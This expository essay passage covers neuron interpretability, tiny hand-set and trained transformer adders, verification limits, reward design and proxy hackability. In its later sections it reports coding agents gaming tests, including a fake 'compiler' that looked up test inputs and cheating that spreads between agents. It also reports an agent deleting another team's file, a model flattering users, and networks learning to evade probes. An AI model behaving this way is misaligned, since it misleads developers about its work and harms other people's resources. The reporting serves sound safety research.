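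In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on a newer Qwen model. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Random text is an easy comparison, but the last result would be hard to get from descriptions that were merely plausible.

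In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. When a neuron in a language model fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly it fires, to a running total that later layers read. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

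Shone and Dunlap tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

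*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. Together with the preceding evidence, this is good support for Ngo's side of the argument. Gradient descent seems to produce many parts that people can describe, even though people don't train models to have them.

### From readable parts to an explanation

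Other researchers doubt that this changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives three reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

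Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone could label every component in a radio and still be unable to explain how it picks out one station. To explain a network's answer, researchers also need to know how a great many neurons combine to produce it.

Tigges and colleagues measured this by keeping the most active neurons for each token and setting the others to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The model they used is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, but the 92.2 per cent figure leaves out one block that is always on. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) estimates that the share kept is about 18 per cent once that block is included.

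The reply also applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was smaller in other families, at 6.1-fold for Qwen3 and 1.4-fold for Granite. A person cannot check an explanation with hundreds of thousands of steps per token. An explanation that a person could check would need larger units, each with a short and accurate description, and these are the layers that a designer creates by factorisation. The neuron results identify many of the smallest parts but few of the layers above them.

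Descriptions of neurons are also less exact than the statements that people use in proofs. The proof that a merging routine works can rely on insertion sort because insertion sort's postcondition holds every time. If an argument relied on 100 descriptions, each independently right 95 per cent of the time, all 100 would be right in only about 0.6 per cent of cases. A network may well tolerate many small errors, but someone would have to prove that too. Average loss is a poor guide to whether it does, since a failure that occurs once in a million tokens barely affects the average.

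Partial understanding can still help people find faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work, and now gives more attention to uses such as investigating misbehaviour and catching it as it happens.

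### Training for understanding

Evan Hubinger suggested a way round Flint's argument from numbers. If researchers have a method for inspecting finished networks, they can include its results in the training objective, so that the search selects for understandable networks as well as accurate ones. Flint also preferred shaping a model to be understandable to explaining it afterwards, and cited Cynthia Rudin's case for models that people can read directly.

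Training can improve a measure of interpretability without improving anyone's understanding of the system. Flint's essay describes an experiment by Mike Wu and colleagues, who trained networks for medical diagnosis and rewarded them for being easy to approximate with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. On one task the tree agreed with the network in about 85 to 90 per cent of test cases. Flint was disappointed because the reward had made the network's outputs resemble a tree's, but not its inner workings. The tree was also no help in the remaining cases, where an explanation would have been most useful.

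Thomas McGrath sets out a more ambitious plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). For example, a model trained on texts that work through mathematics in pirate slang will get better at mathematics but will also start to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants to use interpretability tools to split each change to the weights into labelled components, so that developers can keep the mathematics and reject the slang. Simply deleting the pirate component does not work, because training on the texts still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. McGrath says other algorithms can make the selection. The plan is meant for cases where developers cannot write the program themselves but want more control than they get by accepting any network with the right outputs.

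A similar problem arises with *probes*, small classifiers that detect unwanted behaviour from a network's internal activity. A network trained against a probe may learn to change that activity so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour, without stopping the behaviour itself. McGrath agrees that simple versions fail in this way. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, the probe instead reads a frozen copy of the model, and its output is used as the reward in training. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward just by changing its own internal activity, although it might still learn to write text in which the probe misses hallucinations. McGrath reports that the method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. He was surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained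 model. These results are encouraging, but they are one company's account of its own method on one kind of behaviour.

Using interpretability in training also makes it less useful as an independent check, for the same reason that a statistical bound fails when the search has already used the tests. McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs fast tools, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. But McGrath notes that the most successful tools so far all make the same assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a network that learned to evade one might evade the others. Reading neurons directly may avoid that assumption, and could serve as a separate test as long as nobody has trained against it.

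## One small network with weights set by hand and by training

Stockfish's two evaluations were different kinds of program, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of how each was made. AdderBoard, a 2026 contest, comes closer. Entrants try to build the smallest *transformer*, the type of network behind language models, that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. The organiser, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, accepts both weights set by hand and weights found by training, and tests both in the same way.

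A transformer reads a row of symbols and predicts the next one. It adds its prediction to the end of the row and repeats, so the answer to a sum comes out one digit at a time. An *attention head* scores the earlier places in the row and averages the information from them, giving more weight to places with higher scores. A small feed-forward part then does further arithmetic on the result. The contest's rules forbid the surrounding code from pairing up digits or keeping track of carries, so the network has to do both.

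Entries must get at least 99 per cent of the test sums right, and the one with the fewest parameters wins. One version of the contest's leaderboard listed 21 hand-set entries, the smallest with 10 parameters, and 19 trained ones, the smallest with 62. Both of these got every test sum right, as did the other 20 hand-set entries, one of them provisionally. Only eight of the 19 trained entries did. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a smaller trained network, with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a smaller hand-set one, with 5.

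### A hand-set adder with five parameters

An AI agent designed Ganesan's network from the contest rules in eight minutes for $1.05. The network still counts as hand-designed for the purpose of guarantees, because the agent chose each weight for a stated reason and did no training.

The network receives each number with its units digit first, padded with zeros to ten digits and followed by one more zero. Each number therefore takes up 11 places, and the answer comes straight after the two numbers. To line up the columns, the network labels positions with a fixed wave that repeats every 11 places, so the units digits of both numbers and of the answer share a label, as do the tens digits, and so on.

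The network uses two heads to write a digit. Head A averages the two digits in the current column, and a weight of 2 turns the average into their sum. Head B checks the previous column for a carry by computing (s − o)/3, where s is the sum of that column's two digits and o is the answer digit already written there.

This works because s − o shows whether the previous column produced a carry. Let c be the carry into that column, either 0 or 1. If s + c was less than 10, the network wrote o = s + c, so s − o is 0 or −1. If s + c was 10 or more, it wrote o = s + c − 10, so s − o is 10 or 9. The network treats any value of s − o above 4.5 as a carry.

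To choose the digit, the network places 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart, like a clock with ten hours. It turns one step for each unit of the total and picks the nearest digit. Thirteen steps end at 3, so the ten drops out without any further work. For 47 + 85, the steps are:

| Column | Digits | s − o in previous column | Carry | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7, 5 | 0 (only padding) | 0 | 12 | 2 |
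| Tens | 4, 8 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 0, 0 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0, 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining digits are zeros, and the answer is 132. The argument has the same form as the proof for insertion sort: if every digit so far is right, the next one is right too. But the argument applies to exact arithmetic, which the network only approximates.

### A trained adder with 57 parameters

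MicroAdder also puts its digits on a circle. Zarechnev imposed the circle, and training set its size, starting angle and spacing. The ten digits ended up on an arc of 69 degrees. Zarechnev concludes from an analysis of the weights that one attention head selects places by position alone and passes on the digits there. Two units in the feed-forward part then detect carries. With only one unit, the model got about 60 per cent of individual symbols right.

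Zarechnev gives two accounts of how the model handles carries. The introduction to *MicroAdder* says the model computes them from the input digits because it cannot use its earlier outputs. But the model writes the units digit first, so those outputs are available, and a later passage says that when forced to reuse weights, the model learned to pass the carry through its earlier outputs. Anyone who wanted to prove the 57-parameter version correct would first have to establish which account is true of it.

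People contributed a good deal to this trained system. Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter design and shrank it in twelve steps, often by inspecting the trained weights and merging or fixing the values of those that had become similar or useless. One idea, a rotation that lets attention distinguish the position attending from the position attended to, came from an entry with hand-set weights.

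The choice of training examples also mattered. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens in one random column in ten, so long chains of carries are very rare in random sums. Zarechnev made 80 per cent of the early examples heavy in carries, then reduced the share on a fixed schedule. An earlier recipe used 30 per cent and withdrew these examples whenever accuracy rose, which made accuracy fall again. About one random start in ten succeeded with the earlier recipe on a 75-parameter version, compared with three out of three with the new recipe on a 74-parameter version. Zarechnev calls this a success rate of 100 per cent, but three successes in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time even if the true rate were 37 per cent. For the 57-parameter model, Zarechnev lists one starting seed known to work.

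The model learns suddenly. In a typical run, it gets 50 to 70 per cent of symbols right while almost none of its answers are fully correct. The share of fully correct answers then rises to over 90 per cent within a few thousand steps.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

Setting weights by hand shows that a network of a given size can represent addition. Gradient descent can find such weights only if a downhill route leads to them from a random start, and there may not be one. Papailiopoulos gives this as the reason hand-set entries can be so much smaller than trained ones.

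The designer of a 36-parameter entry with hand-set weights doubts that training could find it. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains that the network keeps the whole running sum in a single number and produces enormous output scores, which would probably make training unstable. The network also needs more precise arithmetic than people normally use in training. The designer says that hand-coding has limits too, writing "I can hand code this one but not the one for writing poetry."

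The ratio of 57 to 5 is a poor measure of the gap because parameter counts depend on the counting rules. The same designer counts 95 parameters in the 36-parameter network if every non-zero weight is included. He later produced a version with 9, which a comment in the code of *TinyAdder* describes as pushing the rules. In the session after the five-parameter result, Ganesan's agents reduced the count to one by rewriting the other four parameters as constants in the code. AdderBoard does not count fixed position labels, whereas a parallel contest described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* counts even frozen parameters.

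*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compares small networks whose weights were written by a language model from plain-language specifications with networks of the same architectures trained on examples. One task was to check the Luhn checksum used on payment cards, which doubles every other digit and tests whether a total is divisible by 10. The written network was right on every possible 16-digit number. The trained networks were still at chance, about 50 per cent, after 10 million examples.

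One likely reason is that a network gains almost nothing from learning only part of the checksum rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for random digits, knowing all but one of them doesn't help determine whether the number is valid. Addition allows partial progress, because a network can get the units digit right while the rest are wrong. The result doesn't hold for every exact rule. With better-tuned training, networks learned to recognise valid Sudoku grids with 100 per cent accuracy on every kind of grid tested, and the researchers withdrew an earlier claim that training could not find this rule. The comparison also favours the written networks in one respect, since their author could read the rule, while the trained networks were given only examples of it.

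### What the test establishes

AdderBoard tests each entry on 10 edge cases and 10,000 random pairs, out of about 10²⁰ possible pairs. By the rule of three, an entry that passes all the random tests has a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. That bound still allows up to about 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong sums, and it is the same whether the weights were set by hand or by training.

Even this bound should be treated with caution, because the random pairs come from a published seed and entrants can keep adjusting a network until it passes. Ganesan's network also passed 10,000 pairs from a seed hidden from the agent, which is better evidence. But random pairs barely test long carries. A set of 10,000 has about a 2 per cent chance of including a carry that passes through six or more columns in a row, so the evidence on long carries comes almost entirely from the ten edge cases.

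Trained networks do fail in rare cases like these. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) trained transformers to judge whether a proposed binary sum was correct. They trained 150 models each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers, and all passed two checks of up to 20,000 pairs of numbers each, including near-miss answers. On held-out pairs, 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models still made errors. The ten faulty 10-bit models all failed on different inputs. Ten well-chosen tests would have exposed them all, but a 95 per cent chance of doing so by random sampling would have required about 3 million tests, or 96 per cent of the held-out cases.

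They also prove that choosing the tests more cleverly can't avoid this. For any transformer in a simplified class and any pattern of input bits, some competitor, allowed one extra attention head and slightly more working space, behaves identically except on inputs with that pattern. Each test can rule out only one of these competitors, so the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the length of the input. Doing better requires information about the network's weights or how it was made.

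### What a proof would require

The information that comes with a hand-set network can be wrong. In one of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, which works out the day of the week, the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off. Testing easily revealed the error. Another written network, which finds shortest paths, passed every test on maps of up to 200 points but gives wrong answers for distances above 4,096.

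Rounding can also invalidate a derivation that is correct in exact arithmetic. The 36-parameter adder needs at least 11 significant digits to hold its running sum, but single-precision numbers have about seven. Near 10 billion, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1,024 apart. The designer therefore used double precision, and the derivation would not hold on hardware that used lower precision without warning.

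The five-parameter adder seems to have more room for error. Its attention always gives the other columns some weight. If the scores are 60 times the cosine of the difference in position on the wave, as Ganesan's description suggests, each digit in a neighbouring column gets about 0.007 per cent of the weight of a digit in the right one. This would shift the sum by less than 0.01, and the network writes a wrong digit only if the total is off by about 0.5. Ganesan reports tests of the network but no proof. A proof would have to establish these figures for the actual code, including rounding in the exponentials and cosines. It would also have to show how the answer digit gets its minus sign, because Ganesan describes head B as averaging three digits but does not explain the sign.

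Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how to handle rounding in simpler networks. Single precision represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly. If a layer's inputs and weights are whole numbers, and the sizes of the terms in each sum add up to no more than 2²⁴, the computer can add the terms in any order without rounding. Checking the network's output on every input then proves that it is exact. They proved 12 of their 15 written networks exact on stated ranges of inputs, one of them after the constant was corrected. One of these networks adds 8-bit numbers and performs four other operations, and checking all 327,680 inputs took 4.5 seconds.

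Larger ranges need an argument that groups inputs together. The checksum network has 10¹⁶ possible inputs, but the digits affect its answer only through a total that can take 145 values, so checking those values is enough. A similar argument should work for the five-parameter adder. Each answer digit would depend on two digits in the current column, two in the previous column and one earlier carry, if someone proved that the other columns have a negligible effect. That would leave 20,000 combinations to check per column instead of 10²⁰ sums. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not certify any transformer, and none of the AdderBoard entries described here has a published proof.

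The specification and the standard of proof would be the same for MicroAdder. Without a designer's derivation to start from, someone would have to work out which digits affect each answer digit, bound the influence of the rest and check the remaining combinations. If the model uses digits further along a chain of carries, there may be many more combinations to check. Training does not rule out such a proof. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova that proved trained networks correct on algorithmic tasks.

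## How an optimisation target carries the designer's intentions

Every sum has one right answer, so an AdderBoard entry that gets more sums right is closer to what the organiser wants. Few tasks can be scored this directly. The developers of a chatbot may want it to be helpful and honest, but they have to train it on something a computer can score, and a chatbot that scores well may still be unhelpful or dishonest.

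People who design by hand also leave things out of their specifications. The specification that de Gouw and colleagues wrote for TimSort did not require it to sort, so a program that did nothing would have met it. TimSort sorts anyway, because Tim Peters made each choice with the aim of writing a sorting program. If a search had used the same specification as its target, nothing would have steered it towards sorting.

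### Where intentions enter

The loss or reward defines what counts as a better result, but designers also express their intentions through the training data. Zarechnev, for example, filled MicroAdder's early training with additions that require carrying. When a system learns by acting, designers choose the environment in which it practises. Stockfish's developers test new networks at both short and long time limits, so they are unlikely to adopt a network that is good only in fast games.

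Constraints limit what a search can return, whatever the score. Hoos allowed only alternatives that do the same job, and Stockfish's hand-written rules prevent illegal moves. People also decide when to stop and whether to train again. They may reject a finished system using standards that the target doesn't contain, as engineers did when they retuned the costs in ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

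### What a reward can express

Most of the theory concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by acting. At each step the system is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Training is a search for the policy with the highest total reward on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. The standard kind of reward, a *Markov reward*, depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state.

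Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and must paint one red and the other blue, in either order. Let R₁ and B₁ be the rewards for painting the first room red or blue, and R₂ and B₂ the rewards for the second. The acceptable results earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂. The unacceptable ones, with both rooms the same colour, earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, R₁ + B₁ + R₂ + B₂, so the two acceptable results can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. If a designer gives both acceptable results the highest possible reward, painting both rooms the same colour earns that reward too.

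Another of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

A designer can solve the painting problem by including the first room's colour in the state in the second room. More generally, the reward could depend on the whole history. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are reasonable to learn from.

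They also show that, given a full description of a finite environment and a task, an efficient algorithm can either find a reward that expresses the task or report that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know where a system will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if they understand the task perfectly.

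### Adding rewards for progress

A reward for reaching a goal may come too rarely to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a charger, and a designer adds 1 point for every step towards it. If the robot steps back and forth, it collects a point every two steps, and with enough time it earns more than it would by reaching the charger.

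Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and makes each added reward the change in potential. If the potential is minus the distance to the charger, a step closer earns 1 point and a step away costs 1, so stepping back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole route the intermediate terms cancel:

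(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

Every route from the same start to the charger therefore gets the same bonus, however long it is. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step, the added reward becomes γ times the next state's potential, minus the current state's potential, and the terms cancel in the same way.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

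This guarantee is about the target, and anyone can check the argument for it. But it only ensures that the best policy under the original reward is still the best under the shaped reward. If the original reward left out something the designer cares about, the shaped reward leaves it out too. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that training will find the best policy.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

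A reward that stands in for what the designer wants is a *proxy*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, provided the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms.

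The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise cleans nothing. It averages 1.2 on both the proxy and the owner's own measure. Another policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which is worth 2 to the owner but scores only 1 on the proxy, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

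Skalse and colleagues proved that, if policies can choose actions at random, every proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

Their proof is short for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between these two gives a range of mixtures, depending on the coin's bias. Any other policy matches one mixture on the true reward and one on the proxy. Suppose the first mixture uses the best policy 70 per cent of the time and the second uses it 50 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent mixture is then worse than this other policy on the true reward but better on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. An unhackable proxy therefore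 requires the two percentages to be equal for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Their proof for policies without memory is longer.

Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, does not help. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

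Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. A dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters if its reward would not rate this as an improvement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to ordinary concerns. It starts from an existing policy, such as typical human driving, and counts hacking only when optimising the proxy produces a policy that is worse than the existing one by the true reward.

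The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a simplified reward is safe to optimise, but it doesn't show that optimising one will usually end badly. To judge how likely a bad outcome is, it helps to know how the simplified reward and the true reward diverge as optimisation continues.

### How optimising one good can ruin another

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who cares about several things that all draw on limited resources, but who includes only some of them in the target.

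Suppose two goods, in amounts a and b, share a budget of 100 units. The designer values them at √a + √b, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The optimisation target is only √a. Both amounts start at 36, which leaves 28 units unspent.

| a | b | Target √a | Value √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 6 | 12 |
| 49 | 36 | 7 | 13 |
| 64 | 36 | 8 | 14 |
| 81 | 19 | 9 | 13.4 |
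| 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first the optimiser spends the unused budget, and both the target and the value rise. When a reaches 64 the budget has run out, so any further increase in a has to come from b. The value is then 14, close to the maximum of 14.14, which requires 50 units of each good. From there the target keeps rising while the value falls, dropping below its starting level when a reaches about 95. The last unit moved from b to a does the most harm, lowering the value by 0.95 while raising the target by 0.05.

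A designer who checked the system early would see the target and the value rise together, and might conclude that the target was good.

In their general model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, everything missing from the target ends at its lowest possible level, because the optimiser could convert anything left into a higher score. Here b can't go below zero, which limits the damage, but in other cases the missing goods can fall much further. If every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad, and at least one missing good can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete target eventually brings the value below any given level.

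They also simulated a system that recommends online content. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two of these the target included.

These results hold only if the goods compete for resources and the optimiser is powerful enough to keep optimising. Training often stops long before the results would apply. The model is mainly useful for explaining why the same target can work well under weak optimisation and badly under strong optimisation.

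### How often recent models game their targets

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on a target in a way its designers did not want. Skalse and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of following the course. In another case, an evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who found that optimising hand-made proxies led to gaming in five of nine settings.

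Many recent measurements use coding agents, language models that write, run and revise programs. The target is usually a set of automated tests, so researchers can check whether programs that pass the tests also do the intended job.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the highest-performing model tested, cheated on 54 per cent of the tasks in one set, even though the researchers had written their prompts to minimise cheating. Models cheated less on a second set, drawn from a different coding benchmark. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models showed a smaller improvement.

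Impossible tasks give a clean measure, but they are unlike most real work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 tasks that could be done properly, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as the written instructions said real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

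All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points under three ways of organising its repeated attempts. Larger tasks tended to produce larger gaps. The gap that one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the inputs of the visible tests.

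That compiler is a clear case of specification gaming. A database whose features work separately but not together may just be unfinished, so the gap does not measure how often deliberate cheating occurs. In either case, a developer who relied on the visible tests would think the program was much better than it was.

The studies also seem to disagree about stronger models. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, while in Zhao and colleagues' tests they had smaller gaps. Both results make sense if a stronger model is better at finding a way round an impossible test and at building a program that really works.

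How often an agent cheats depends on its situation as well as on the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting a cheat gave little protection, since 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. An agent's low rate of cheating when alone is therefore a poor guide to how often it will cheat in a team.

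In the newest comparison, models differed widely in how often they gamed their tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which tested models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

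The 0.8 per cent figure shows that trained models need not have a high rate of gaming. But repeating one scenario five times gives less information than testing five different ones, so the result is weaker evidence about situations unlike the 25 tested.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, suggests that training on results may encourage gaming whatever the task, because working out what the grader will accept is a good way to score highly under almost any reward. The researchers set out to test this hypothesis on successive versions of one OpenAI model. If it is right, a better reward for each task would not remove the general habit, and gaming learned on one task could spread into wider misbehaviour.

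### Targets written in ordinary language

Developers of language models now write down what they want in documents that people can read. OpenAI's Model Spec defines how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. Anthropic's constitution serves a similar purpose for its Claude models.

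Gradient descent needs numbers, so developers have to turn the text into scores or examples. Anthropic described one method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model drafts answers, criticises them against written principles and revises them, and the developers train it on the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. The developers train another model on many of these judgements, and its score becomes the reward. In 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a related method for its safety policies. Developers first train a model on examples of reasoning that refers to the relevant policy. A second model, which can read the policy, then grades new answers, and these grades provide the reward.

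In both methods, the optimisation target is a grader's reading of the document, applied to prompts that the developers chose, rather than the document itself. A model can therefore score well by conforming to the grader's misreadings of the text, and it may never be trained to follow clauses that the prompts do not cover.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They used 596 short conversations, each testing one of 225 points in the document. In one conversation, the developer's instructions tell the model to reply only with a single haiku, so it should write just one even though the user asks for three.

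GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, with access to the Model Spec and a note on what compliance meant in that case. An answer counted as compliant if the median of five grades was 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score in a test that it also graded. It may have been the most compliant model, but a model that misreads a clause could break the rule and then, as grader, miss the breach. The researchers reduced this risk by checking their notes, and the grades based on them, against human judgements of sample answers. With 596 prompts, chance makes each figure uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way, so the last two Thinking models are hard to tell apart.

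The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, though Guo and Wolfe note that the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models, which would lower their scores. The best model still broke the rules in about one case in nine, even though the prompts were simple, everyday ones not designed to trick it. The researchers did not weight the prompts by importance.

Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but that grading was more accurate when the grader also had a note on each case. So a capable model given the whole document did not always interpret it as intended. With a formal specification, by contrast, a proof checker will give the same result as the author's own judgement on whether a given list is in order.

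Tests of other companies' models find similar gaps. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed as a minimum standard that a model should consistently satisfy its developer's written rules, as judged by the developer's own models. They tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements, and the published version reports inconsistencies of up to 20 per cent. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence available to outsiders about how models behave and how developers train them to follow their specifications.

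A written document such as the Model Spec improves on a bare reward because anyone can read it, point to a clause and show that a model broke it. With only a reward, people may not be able to tell whether strange behaviour is a fault in the model or something the designers asked for.

### Correcting the target

Designers can correct a target they got wrong by watching what the system does, changing the reward or the data, and training again. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had caused the model to flatter users. The company later traced the problem partly to an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

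Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated correction can work in their model too. In the example with two goods, suppose the designer steps in when a is 64 and b is 36. Another unit of b would add about 0.083 to the value, while losing a unit of a would reduce it by about 0.063, so the designer changes the target to √b. The optimiser moves resources back to b until each good has 50 units and the value reaches its maximum of 14.14. The designer has to stop it there, because otherwise it will keep reducing a.

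The proof needs several conditions. The optimiser must not waste resources, so it may reduce b only to raise a. Without this condition, the designer gets the best guaranteed result by switching the system off at once. The system must also change the world slowly compared with how often the designer steps in, and must not interfere with the designer's corrections.

The model also requires the designer to see the current amounts of everything that matters, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice. In *SpecBench*, for example, a developer who sees only the visible tests finds nearly perfect scores and has no reason to correct anything.

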